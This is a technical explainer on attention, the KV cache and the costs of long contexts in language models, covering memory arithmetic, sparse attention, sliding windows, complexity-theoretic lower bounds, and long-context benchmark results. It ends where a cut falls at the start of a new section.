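# Choosing what a language model keeps in memory over long contexts

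## How a language model reads earlier text, and what that costs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The tokens it has received or produced in the current session are its context. Developers have raised the maximum context length from one or two thousand tokens in early models to a million or more. Nearly all current models read their context through a mechanism called attention. In its basic form, attention stores data for every earlier token and uses all of it to process each new one, so storage and computation both grow with the length of the text.

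*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 family, gives 3.94 characters per token for English. At that rate, a million tokens of English is somewhat longer than *War and Peace*. The same text takes more tokens in other languages. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) counted tokens in 1,997 sentences professionally translated into many languages. With the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the average sentence took 27 tokens in English and 182 in Telugu.

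### Queries, keys and values

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind these models. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion learned weights, each vector has 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers. Each layer rewrites the vector in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A name on the first page of a contract can therefore affect how the model handles a pronoun on page forty only through attention.

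Each layer runs many attention computations side by side. These are its heads, and Llama 3 70B has 64 of them per layer. A head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices of learned weights and gets three shorter vectors, each 128 numbers long in this model. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match against search terms, and the value like the content that a match passes on. With the queries of all tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and likewise the keys in K and the values in V, one head computes

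$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where d_k is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of query and key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by √d_k keeps long vectors from producing very large scores, which would push the softmax into a range where training barely makes progress.

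This example uses the sentence "The dog barked loudly", with each word as one token. Each query and key has four numbers, so √d_k is 2, and the query for "loudly" is (2, 0, 2, 0). The numbers here are invented; in a real model they come from training.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | First number of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 4 |
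| barked | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.53 | 10 |
| loudly | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |

Each score is a dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For "barked" that is 2×1 + 0×0 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 4. The softmax raises e to the power of each halved score, which gives 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each of these by their total, 13.8. The head's output is the weighted average of the four values. Its first number is about 6.6, most of which comes from "barked".

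A model that generates text can't use later tokens, so a mask sets their scores to minus infinity and the softmax gives them a weight of zero. In "The dog barked loudly", the query for "The" is compared with one key (its own), "dog" with two, "barked" with three and "loudly" with four. That makes ten comparisons for four tokens, and n(n + 1)/2 for n tokens. Attention that compares every query with its own key and all earlier keys is called full attention.

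### Why the model stores keys and values

Suppose the next token is "outside". To process it, the model uses the keys and values of the four tokens before it. It doesn't need their queries, because the query of "dog" served only to compute the output for "dog". The old keys and values also stay the same, because the mask makes the vector for "dog" depend only on "The" and "dog" in every layer. So the program computes each key and value once, stores them, and discards the query. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) gives the procedure in a few lines of code. Each step takes the new token and the old keys and values, appends a new key and a new value for each head, and returns the longer lists.

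This store is called the KV cache, and an entry is what the model stores for one token in one layer. Each entry reflects only the text up to and including its token. If someone pastes in a report and puts a question at the end, the model writes every entry for the report before it reaches the question. A scheme that discards entries at that point has to rely on a prediction of what the question will be.

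### Prefill and decode

Running a model has two phases with different bottlenecks, which Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*. In prefill, the model reads the whole input in one pass and fills the cache. The hardware can process all the tokens in parallel, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Every step has to fetch the model's weights and the whole cache from the GPU's main memory to produce one new token per request, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

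Companies that serve models decode for many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves every request in the batch. The cache must still be read separately for each request, because each has its own. Pope and colleagues describe a model with over 500 billion weights that handles 512 requests of 2,048 tokens each. If every attention head has its own keys and values, the cache takes up 3 terabytes, three times the size of the model.

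On small hardware, cache size limits how many people one chip can serve. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, examine Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia L4, a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The weights take about 16 GB and each 4,096-token prompt takes half a gigabyte of cache, so at most 15 such prompts fit in the remaining memory. Prompts that open with identical text can share the cache entries for it, and if the first 90% of every prompt is the same, the limit rises to 139. Reuse also helps within one long session, where a system that has kept the cache from earlier rounds needs to process only the newly added tokens, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026).

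### The arithmetic for a million tokens

Llama 3 70B is a convenient example, although Meta extended the family only to 128,000 tokens. A million-token text has 1,000,000 × 1,000,001 / 2 pairs of tokens, or about 5 × 10¹¹. Each of the 64 heads in each of the 80 layers would have to score every pair, for a total of about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ comparisons in one reading of the text.

At a million tokens, attention takes about nine times as many operations as the rest of the model. Scoring one pair and adding in its value takes about 512 operations when the vectors have 128 numbers, so attention needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations in total. Pope and colleagues estimate that the rest of the model uses two operations per weight for each token, which comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

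Attention is a small part of the work at a few thousand tokens. By the same count, for the smaller Llama 3 8B, it reaches half of the work at around 61,000 tokens and three quarters at 192,000. Measured times are similar. *HieraSparse* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that, for an example model of that size, attention takes 50% of prefill time at 64,000 tokens and 80% at 192,000.

The memory follows from a short formula, which Li, Wang and Chen (2026) give in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of cache management:

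bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per vector × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per vector, so at 2 bytes per number the product is 327,680 bytes per token. A million tokens therefore occupy about 328 GB. The model's weights take another 140 GB at the same precision. An H100, for years Nvidia's standard data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory.

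Decoding then reads those 328 GB for every token it generates. At 2 terabytes per second, a typical speed for GPU memory, that takes a sixth of a second per token. Spreading the cache over several GPUs shortens this time but doesn't reduce the total amount of data read. Li and colleagues calculate that a 70B model given a 128,000-token prompt reads about 1.5 petabytes from its cache while generating a 32,000-token answer, even though the cache never exceeds about 50 GB.

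The slowdown also appears on a single small GPU. Kannekanti and colleagues measured 48 milliseconds per output token for Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 tokens in the cache, and 185 milliseconds with 64,000. About half of that increase came from their software copying the whole cache at every step, not from attention.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

The 328 GB figure already includes a large saving. LLaMA 65B, Meta's biggest model of early 2023, also had 80 layers and 64 heads, but each head had its own keys and values. Its cache took 2,621,440 bytes per token, according to *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a company blog post from three.dev. A million tokens would have needed 2.6 terabytes, eight times as much.

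Shazeer had proposed an extreme form of the remedy in 2019. In multi-query attention, the heads of a layer keep separate queries but share a single key and a single value. On a small translation model, this cut decoding time from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token, while BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5. The loss in quality was more noticeable in larger models. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) also saw unstable training with multi-query attention. As a compromise, they suggested grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups that each share one key and one value.

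They started with T5-XXL, an existing Google model, averaged the key and value matrices within each group of attention heads, and trained the result for another 5% of the original computation. The average score over seven summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks was 47.2 for the original, 46.6 with one shared head and 47.1 with eight. Time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.24 with one head and 0.28 with eight, so eight heads gave nearly all of the speedup and lowered the score by only 0.1 points. The inputs were at most 2,048 tokens long, so the comparison doesn't show how sharing affects a model that has to find one detail among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

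Llama 3 70B uses eight groups of eight query heads, which is where its factor of eight comes from. Other models have chosen differently:

| Model | Layers | Query heads | Key-value heads | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 80 | 64 | 64 | 2,560 KiB | 2,621 GB |
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 32 | 32 | 512 KiB | 524 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 64 | 8 | 320 KiB | 328 GB |
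| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 128 KiB | 131 GB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | 4 | 56 KiB | 57 GB |

(The last column is calculated from the formula; none of these models handles a million tokens as released.) Sharing keys and values shrinks the cache and reduces memory traffic, but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. In Llama 3 70B, each of the 64 query heads in a layer still computes its own scores.

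### FlashAttention

Until 2022 the scores were a bigger memory problem than the cache. Standard code computed the full table of scores for a prompt, wrote it to the GPU's main memory, and read it back for the softmax. For a million-token prompt, the table has 10¹² cells per head, so the 64 heads of a single layer would need 128 terabytes at 2 bytes per cell.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to get the same result without storing the table. The program cuts the keys and values into blocks and brings one block at a time into the small, fast memory on the chip. For each query, it keeps three running quantities: the largest score so far, the sum of the exponentials, and the weighted sum of the values. These let it compute the softmax without having all the scores in a row at once.

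In the example of the dog, suppose the first block holds "The" and "dog", with scaled scores of 0 and 1. The program subtracts the larger score from each and takes exponentials, which gives 0.37 and 1. These sum to 1.37, and the weighted sum of the values is 0.37 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 4.37. The second block has scores of 2 and 1. The largest score is now 2, so the program multiplies both old totals by e⁻¹, or 0.37, and adds the new terms. The sum of exponentials becomes 1.87 and the weighted sum 12.34. Dividing the weighted sum by the sum of exponentials gives 6.6, the same as before, and the program never held more than two scores at once.

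Dao and colleagues prove that the extra memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text, while the arithmetic still grows with its square. In their test of a training step on a GPT-2 model with 1,024 tokens, the number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion because the program recomputes scores instead of storing them. But traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Later versions have followed each new generation of GPUs, and the gains have become modest. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4. All these versions make the same number of comparisons and keep a KV cache of the same size. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, proofs limit how much any shortcut can help.

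### Sliding windows

The crudest way to make fewer comparisons is sliding-window attention, which restricts each token to a fixed number W of the most recent tokens. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned a version of this in 2017, and Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) built it into *Mistral 7B* with W = 4,096. With that window, a million tokens require about 4 × 10⁹ comparisons per head and layer instead of 5 × 10¹¹. The cache also stops growing once its W slots are full. The entry for position i goes into slot i mod W, so each later entry overwrites the one that has just left the window. In Mistral 7B the cache never exceeds 512 MiB.

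Jiang and colleagues argue that older text still has an influence, because a token in layer 2 can draw on an earlier token that drew on even earlier ones in layer 1. Information can therefore travel up to 4,096 tokens per layer, for a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens over 32 layers.

Kannekanti and colleagues tested this by hiding a five-digit number in filler text and asking Mistral 7B for it at the end. The model found the number in all 72 trials where it was up to 4,089 tokens away, and in none of the 62 where it was 4,098 or more away. With the same weights but the window switched off, it succeeded at every distance tested in 8,000-token prompts, so the window caused the failures. The indirect route through the layers may still carry the gist of older text, but it did not carry an exact number in this test. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, beyond the length the model was built for,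 it produced gibberish without the window but could still retrieve nearby information with it.

### The choices open to a designer

With a sliding window, position alone determines what the model keeps, whatever the text. Designers have looked for more discriminating ways to save computing resources. These methods differ in which resources they save and in whether a bad choice can be corrected later.

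- Delete entries. Eviction removes selected entries from the cache for good, which saves both memory and reading. A rule or a trained scorer has to pick them before the later questions arrive.
- Shrink them. Compression merges several entries into one or stores each in fewer bytes. By three.dev's count, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model released in September 2026, gets by with 890 bytes per token.
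- Read fewer of them. Sparse attention keeps the entries and lets each query read only some, often on the advice of an indexer, a small and cheap scorer. A poor pick for one query does no harm to the next, but the memory stays occupied.
- Replace them by a fixed-size state. Linear attention and state space models fold each new token into a memory that never grows. The model can then no longer look up a single past token as a separate item.
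- Keep the text elsewhere. With retrieval, a program searches an outside store and brings passages back into the context. With compaction, a shorter written summary takes the place of earlier parts of the session.

Many designs combine several of these, and hybrid models give different layers different kinds of memory. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 model releases up to September 2026 and found that a growing number were hybrids, but that models had not converged on a single design.

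## How much can be skipped in principle, and a measurement on six novels

Theorists have looked for limits that hold for every way of saving work on attention. Their results concern the worst case, typically showing that any sufficiently fast method must fail on some input, which may look nothing like a contract or a novel. Most results on running time also depend on an unproved conjecture, and the one usually cited turned out to be false in October 2026.

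### Attention as a search for one pair

The running-time results start from a problem called Orthogonal Vectors. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no 1 in the same position. For example, if each vector marks the hours when one person is busy, the task is to decide whether two people, one from each list, are never busy at the same time. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is that no method can solve the problem in n^1.99 steps, or in n to any other fixed power below 2, once the length of the vectors is a large enough multiple of log n.

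Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, showed that a fast way to compute attention would also solve this puzzle. Flipping every bit in the second list and adding some padding turns the puzzle into a search for a pair whose dot product reaches a number t, while all other pairs stay at t − 1 or below. The first list supplies the queries, and the second, multiplied by a constant C, supplies the keys. Every key gets the value 1. Without the softmax's division, the output for a query is the sum of e^(C × dot product) over all keys.

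That sum is at most n·e^(C(t−1)) if there is no matching pair, and at least e^(Ct) for the query in that pair if there is one. Setting C to 2 ln n makes the second bound n times the first, so the n outputs show whether a matching pair exists, even if each has an error of 50%. A program that computed attention in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve Orthogonal Vectors in about n^1.9 steps.

Duman Keles and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary softmax attention, for exact results and for errors proportional to the size of the output, but not for a small fixed error. Alman and Song (2023) covered that case in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, for vectors whose number of entries is proportional to log n, and found a sharp threshold. If the numbers in the queries, keys and values stay well below √(log n), a very accurate approximation takes close to linear time. If they may grow to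 about that size, the same kind of conjecture implies that no method runs in time proportional to n raised to a fixed power below 2.

Fast computation is possible on one side of the threshold because a short polynomial approximates e^x well when x is small. A term such as (q·k)² splits into products of query numbers and key numbers, so a program can add up the key parts once and reuse the totals for every query. But the number of totals grows quickly with the power. For vectors of 128 numbers, the squared term needs 128², or about 16,000, and the fourth power needs 268 million. A head needs large scores to pick out one token among many, and approximating e^x for large scores requires high powers.

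These bounds still allow large reductions in practice. A method that skips 99% of the comparisons at every length does a hundredth of the computation but is still quadratic by this definition.

*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) applies the argument to other architectures. Its example is finding the most similar pair in a large collection of documents. Under the conjecture, any method takes nearly quadratic time to do this, so a model that reads its input in less time can't do it in one pass on every input, however well it is trained. A transformer can, because it makes all the comparisons.

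### The hypothesis that fell

Most of these papers assume the strong exponential time hypothesis, or SETH, in their results. It concerns a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a few switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist when the rules are short, but under SETH their advantage vanishes as the rules get longer: for any saving, even one that reduces 2ⁿ to 2^(0.999n), there is a rule length at which no method achieves it.

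The switch puzzle can be turned into an Orthogonal Vectors problem. We divide the switches into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) possible settings, and give each setting a vector with one position per rule. The position holds 0 if that half-setting satisfies the rule and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-settings, one from each half, together satisfy all the rules exactly when their vectors have no 1 in the same position. A method that solved Orthogonal Vectors in N^1.9 steps would thus solve the switch puzzle in about 2^(0.95n), which SETH rules out.

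In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute SETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives a running time of 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) for any fixed rule length. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the new algorithms are eventually faster than 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0.

The failure of SETH doesn't refute the lower bounds on attention, but it removes the best argument for them. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that the reduction runs in only one direction. A fast method for Orthogonal Vectors would give a fast method for the switches, but nobody knows how to turn the new switch algorithms into a fast method for Orthogonal Vectors. As of November 2026, the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture was still open. Duman Keles and colleagues' theorem holds if one assumes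 that conjecture instead of SETH, because their proof uses SETH only to reach it. The same is true of the bounds in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) that are based on Orthogonal Vectors. Alman and Song start from a nearest-neighbour problem, which Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams had shown to be equivalent to Orthogonal Vectors.

The remaining conjecture deserves less trust than it did a year ago. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) lists several central hypotheses of the field that were refuted within weeks, each by an algebraic algorithm, and refutes another. These refutations removed a separate line of support for the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors with moderately long vectors. In the conjecture's favor, the best known algorithm gains very little over checking every pair. For vectors of length c log n, it takes n^(2 − 1/O(log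 c)) steps, so its advantage shrinks as c grows.

Chukhin also proves, without assuming any conjecture, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need close to n² gates for the problem when the vectors are somewhat longer than that. But such circuits are known to be bad at parity (telling whether a count is odd or even). The recent refutations relied on sums in which positive and negative terms cancel, so a bound for these circuits is weak evidence that a similar attack would fail.

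Two possible substitutes for SETH haven't been refuted, but neither fully replaces it. Brunner and colleagues recommend an older, weaker hypothesis, which can't support a quadratic bound because it allows far larger savings than those considered here. They also mention a version of SETH with no limit on rule length, which the new algorithms don't refute. By the halving trick, this version would still imply that Orthogonal Vectors is hard for very long vectors, but it wouldn't imply this for vectors whose length is a few times log n. That case is the closest to real models, since Llama 3's keys have 128 numbers and log n (base 2) is about 20 when n is a million.

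### Limits that need no conjecture

The result on memory is more certain. Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers*, proved that any program that reproduces attention during generation needs memory proportional to n × d on some inputs, where n is the number of tokens so far and d is the length of a key, provided d is at least proportional to log n. Their proof starts from a classic problem in which one person holds a long string of random bits and sends a single message to a second person, who must then be able to name any bit on request. Since the sender doesn't know which bit will be requested, the message has to be about as long as the string. In a language model, the earlier text corresponds to the string, the cache to the message, and a later query to the request for one bit.

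The theorem allows memory to shrink by a constant factor, such as by storing each number in fewer bits. But it rules out a memory that stays small on every text and still gives the same answers as full attention, which is why a fixed-size state has to lose some information.

Full attention also has limits. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky studied a task in which each token has a number and one attention layer must report, for every token, whether its number and some other token's add up to a multiple of M. For M = 10, a token with 3 matches a token with 7. A single head with very short vectors can do this. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 9 are evenly spaced around a circle. The query for 3 is the point at 3, and the key for each number is its mirror image across the diameter through 0, so the key for 7 also lies at 3. The dot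 product is largest exactly when the two numbers add up to 10 (or 0), and multiplying it by a large constant makes the softmax pick that token.

The task becomes much harder when two other tokens have to complete the sum. A 3 might go with a 2 and a 5, neither of which is relevant without the other, just as one payment in a ledger might cover two invoices. An attention score depends on one query and one key, so the score for the 2 cannot depend on whether there is also a 5. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that for a single layer to solve this task, the number of heads, the vector length and the numerical precision, multiplied together, must grow almost in proportion to the length of the text. Their proof is based on how much information one layer can carry, so the recent fast algorithms for finding three numbers that sum to zero do not affect it. The result does not cover models with many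 layers, which can work in stages.

### Six novels

The hard inputs in these proofs are artificial. In a text of random tokens, where a later query is equally likely to target any of them, the model could not safely skip any token. Ordinary prose repeats itself and has topics, so predicting a given word may require only a fraction of the preceding text.

Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra measured that fraction in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026). They ran six long fiction books through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model in which 10 of the 40 layers use full attention, with 16 query heads each. For every query, they found the smallest set of earlier tokens that holds at least a share p of the total attention, such as 90% for p = 0.9. They call this the top-p set, and they measured how its size changed as the context grew.

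For p = 1, the set contains every token, so it grows in step with the text. For every smaller p tested, the set's average size over books, layers and heads grew more slowly than the text, roughly as a power of its length with an exponent below 1 that depended on p. With an invented exponent of 0.7, for example, a text four times as long would need about 2.6 times as many tokens, so the share of the text that a query uses would fall by about a third. The pattern held throughout the full-attention layers, although heads differed a good deal in how large their sets were and how fast those sets grew.

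The sets are still large. At about 64,000 tokens, 90% of a head's attention on the novels lay in a median of 15.0% of the text, counted in blocks of 16 tokens. That is close to 10,000 tokens for a single query. The figure was 11.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and 2.3% on RULER, a synthetic test that mostly hides facts in irrelevant text. A method tuned on tests like RULER could easily read too little of a novel.

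Lufkin and colleagues found a partial exception in Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, which has no positional encoding, the signal that gives attention the distance between tokens in most models. On the same six books, its top-p sets also grew more slowly than the text, but the curves bent and fluctuated late in the context, and a single power law described them less well. The two models differ in other respects, so the comparison can't show that positional encoding is the cause. The measurements also don't extend past about 260,000 tokens, and extrapolation has failed before. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, fitted a model's attention weights at 4,000 tokens and used the fit to predict how many tokens it would need at 128,000. Their prediction was off by a factor of more than 1.5.

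### The error from reading only the top set

Suppose a program could find the top-p set for free and read nothing else. The error this causes in one head follows from a line of algebra. Let O_top be the weighted average of the values in the top set, with the weights scaled up so that they add to one again, and let O_rest be the same for all the other tokens. If the top set holds exactly a share p of the weight, the full output is

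$$O = p\,O_{\text{top}} + (1-p)\,O_{\text{rest}}$$

The program outputs O_top instead. Subtracting gives

$$O_{\text{top}} - O = (1-p)\,(O_{\text{top}} - O_{\text{rest}})$$

For p = 0.95, the error is one twentieth of the difference between the two partial outputs. If the kept tokens average 7 in some position of the value vector and the ignored ones average 1, the full output is 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 1 = 6.7. The program returns 7, so the error is 0.3. If the ignored tokens also average 7, there is no error. If they average −7, the full output is 6.3 and the error is 0.7. In the earlier barking dog example, dropping "The" leaves 93% of the weight and moves the output from 6.6 to 7.0.

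Yang and Li derive the same identity and use it to show that the error is at most 2(1 − p) times as long as the longest value vector. At p = 0.95, that is a tenth of the longest vector's length. This bound is reassuring only if the value vectors have similar lengths. It also covers only one head in one layer, and a small error there changes the input to every layer above.

### When small weights matter

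A picture of attention weights can show only a few bright spots even when the top set is large. Yang and Li work out a case in which the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about what an untrained model produces. The number of weights above a suitably chosen threshold grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but 90% of the attention is spread over about 61% of the tokens because the many faint weights add up. By their formula, the 61% falls to 24% when the standard deviation is 2 and to 4% when it is 3.

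They also give a general test, based on how far the score of the token ranked j falls below the top score. If this gap is always at least γ log j (up to a constant) for some γ above 1, a fixed number of tokens holds 90% of the attention however long the text becomes. If the gap is always at most γ log j (up to a constant) for some γ below 1, the required number keeps growing. This is because a gap of γ log j makes a token's weight proportional to 1/j^γ, and the sum of these weights levels off only when γ exceeds 1. At γ = 1, simple arithmetic gives a top-p set of about n^p tokens. That is a power law whose exponent depends on p, as in the curves for the novels, though other distributions could produce a similar shape.

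A token with a tiny attention weight can still matter if its value vector is large. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Is Matrix Approximation, Not Choosing from a Bag of Values*, construct an example with two tokens, of which the first receives 66 times as much attention as the second. Keeping only the first gives an error of 98%, while keeping only the second gives 3% because its value vector is much larger. They propose ranking a token with weight a and value v by 2a(O·v) − a²|v|², which measures how much closer the result gets to the full output O when the token's contribution is included. A token with a large weight scores badly if its value has little to do with the output. Using this score in three existing sparse attention methods, with the same budgets, consistently raised accuracy. They had to limit the influence of unusually long value vectors, which otherwise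 dominated the ranking.

The length of the text also matters. In *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the weights as the chances of picking each token and measure how much information the pick carries about the query and the context. They show that dropping an average share δ of the attention changes this information by at most 2[h(δ) + δ log L], where L is the number of tokens and h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. For a 5% drop, the bound is 1.8 bits at 4,096 tokens and 2.6 bits at a million, so a method has to drop less in a longer text to keep the same guarantee. The bound ignores the values, and Gao and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any task.

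Dropping the small weights can even improve the result. Yang and Li analyse a model in which one token has the answer and the rest are noise. If the important token is among the highest-scoring ones, cutting the others gives it more weight and improves the result. When the task is to combine information from the whole text, the same cut makes the result worse. Their controlled experiment showed this reversal, but when they tested a trained model on retrieval and aggregation, they found no statistically significant difference between cutting tokens and keeping them all.

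### Why few per query can mean many in total

All of this concerns one query at a time. If each query needs 15% of a novel, the other 85% can be deleted only if later queries don't need it. Lufkin and colleagues tested whether successive queries need the same tokens. They took sequences of 261,548 tokens from long novels and found the top-p set for each of the last W queries. They then counted what share of the text before those W tokens appeared in at least one set.

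The combined set kept growing as W increased. For the higher values of p, which they use in practice, it grew to include a substantial part of the cache, and with enough queries nearly all of it. Lower values of p gave smaller combined sets for the same number of queries. If every query picked 1% of the tokens at random, 500 queries would together pick about 99% of them. Real queries from neighbouring words tend to pick many of the same tokens, so the set grows more slowly. But an answer from a current model can run to tens of thousands of tokens, each with its own query in every head.

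The measurement has two weaknesses as an argument against deletion. First, a token counts as used even if it barely made it into one set, and losing it might not have changed the output. Second, as W approaches the length of the book, the text before the window shrinks to a few pages, and so many queries can select tokens from those pages that the far end of the curve is bound to be high. The steep part of the curve, where the window is still short compared with the book, is better evidence.

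A detective story shows why the two findings fit together. The colour of a coat in chapter two may get almost no attention for three hundred pages, until one sentence in the last chapter depends on it. At every point in the book a small part of the text is enough, but which part changes. Sparse attention can use these small parts if it can find them with little computation, which Lufkin and colleagues attempt with a tree of summaries. An eviction method has to choose one part to keep before the model reads the last chapter.

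## What models miss when all of the text is available to them

With full attention, the coat in chapter two is still in the cache when the model reaches the last chapter of the detective story, but the model can overlook it. How often that happens varies so much by task that a model's advertised maximum context length is a poor guide to what it can do with a text that long.

### From one hidden sentence to a chain of links

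The best-known test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. He put an out-of-place sentence into a long series of Paul Graham's essays and asked the model about it. The question shares words with the sentence, so attention can find the sentence by matching them. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) notes that early long-context models failed even this test. Newer ones get nearly perfect scores.

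RULER (2024) extends the idea to 13 synthetic tasks. Some hide several facts at once. In others, the model must follow a chain of variables (x2 equals x1, x3 equals x2 and so on), pick out the most common words in a long list, or answer a question using one of many documents.

NoLiMa (2025) removes the wording shared by the question and the relevant text. For example, the question might ask which character has been to Helsinki, when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki. *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models by Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications, reports that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-text pairs require such outside knowledge. A model may therefore answer wrongly because it lacks this knowledge, not because it failed to find the relevant text. But it needs the same knowledge at every length,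 so a lack of knowledge can't explain why scores fall as the text grows.

Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can tell near-identical items apart. For example, a user might ask for a poem about rain eight times in a long chat, then ask for the third one again. Matching words would find all eight poems, so the model also has to track their order.

Graphwalks tests reasoning over a whole document by filling the context with a network of links between meaningless codes. In the harder version, the model starts from one code and follows the links outward step by step (a breadth-first search). The network gets bigger as the text gets longer, so a low score at a million tokens may reflect a harder puzzle as well as a longer text. Latent List avoids this by keeping the number of relevant steps fixed as the text grows. The model works out what a Python list contains after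 a series of operations, and the program is padded with lines that don't affect the result. Padding with operations that cancel each other out lowers scores more than padding with print statements does.

AbsenceBench tests whether a model can identify which pieces of a text are missing. Scores on this task also fall as the text gets longer. The task may be hard partly because a missing sentence has no key in the cache for a query to match.

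### Scores at up to a million tokens

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives MRCR scores for two ranges of length. Agentpedia, a website for developers, lists Graphwalks F1 scores from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos 5. F1 scores penalise both missing and wrongly included codes.

| Test | Model | Shorter texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight similar items | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K tokens) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |
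| MRCR v2, eight similar items | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) |
| Graphwalks, breadth-first search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
| Graphwalks, breadth-first search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points between the two ranges, and its successor lost fewer than 4. Willison (2026) suggested in *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on his software blog, that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems of long contexts. That is fair for recovering a passage that appears word for word in the context, but following many links is harder. On a Graphwalks task that only requires listing the codes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens, 18 points more than on the breadth-first search.

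These numbers don't show how well full attention works, because the companies don't disclose how their models' attention is built. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, lists architecture among the details Anthropic withheld about Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the training data and fine-tuning in general terms but not the attention design. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra also omits it. Any of these models might use sparse attention or a hybrid, so their successes and failures may not be due to full attention.

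The Chinese company MiniMax built its open model M2 with full attention in all 62 layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports RULER scores for the model before fine-tuning. On a task with several hidden facts, it scored 99 at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. On a task that required picking out the most common words in a list, its score fell from 99 at the shorter length to 90 at the longer one. Full attention was enough to find separate facts at these lengths, but the model did worse when the answer depended on counts across the whole list.

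### The middle of the text

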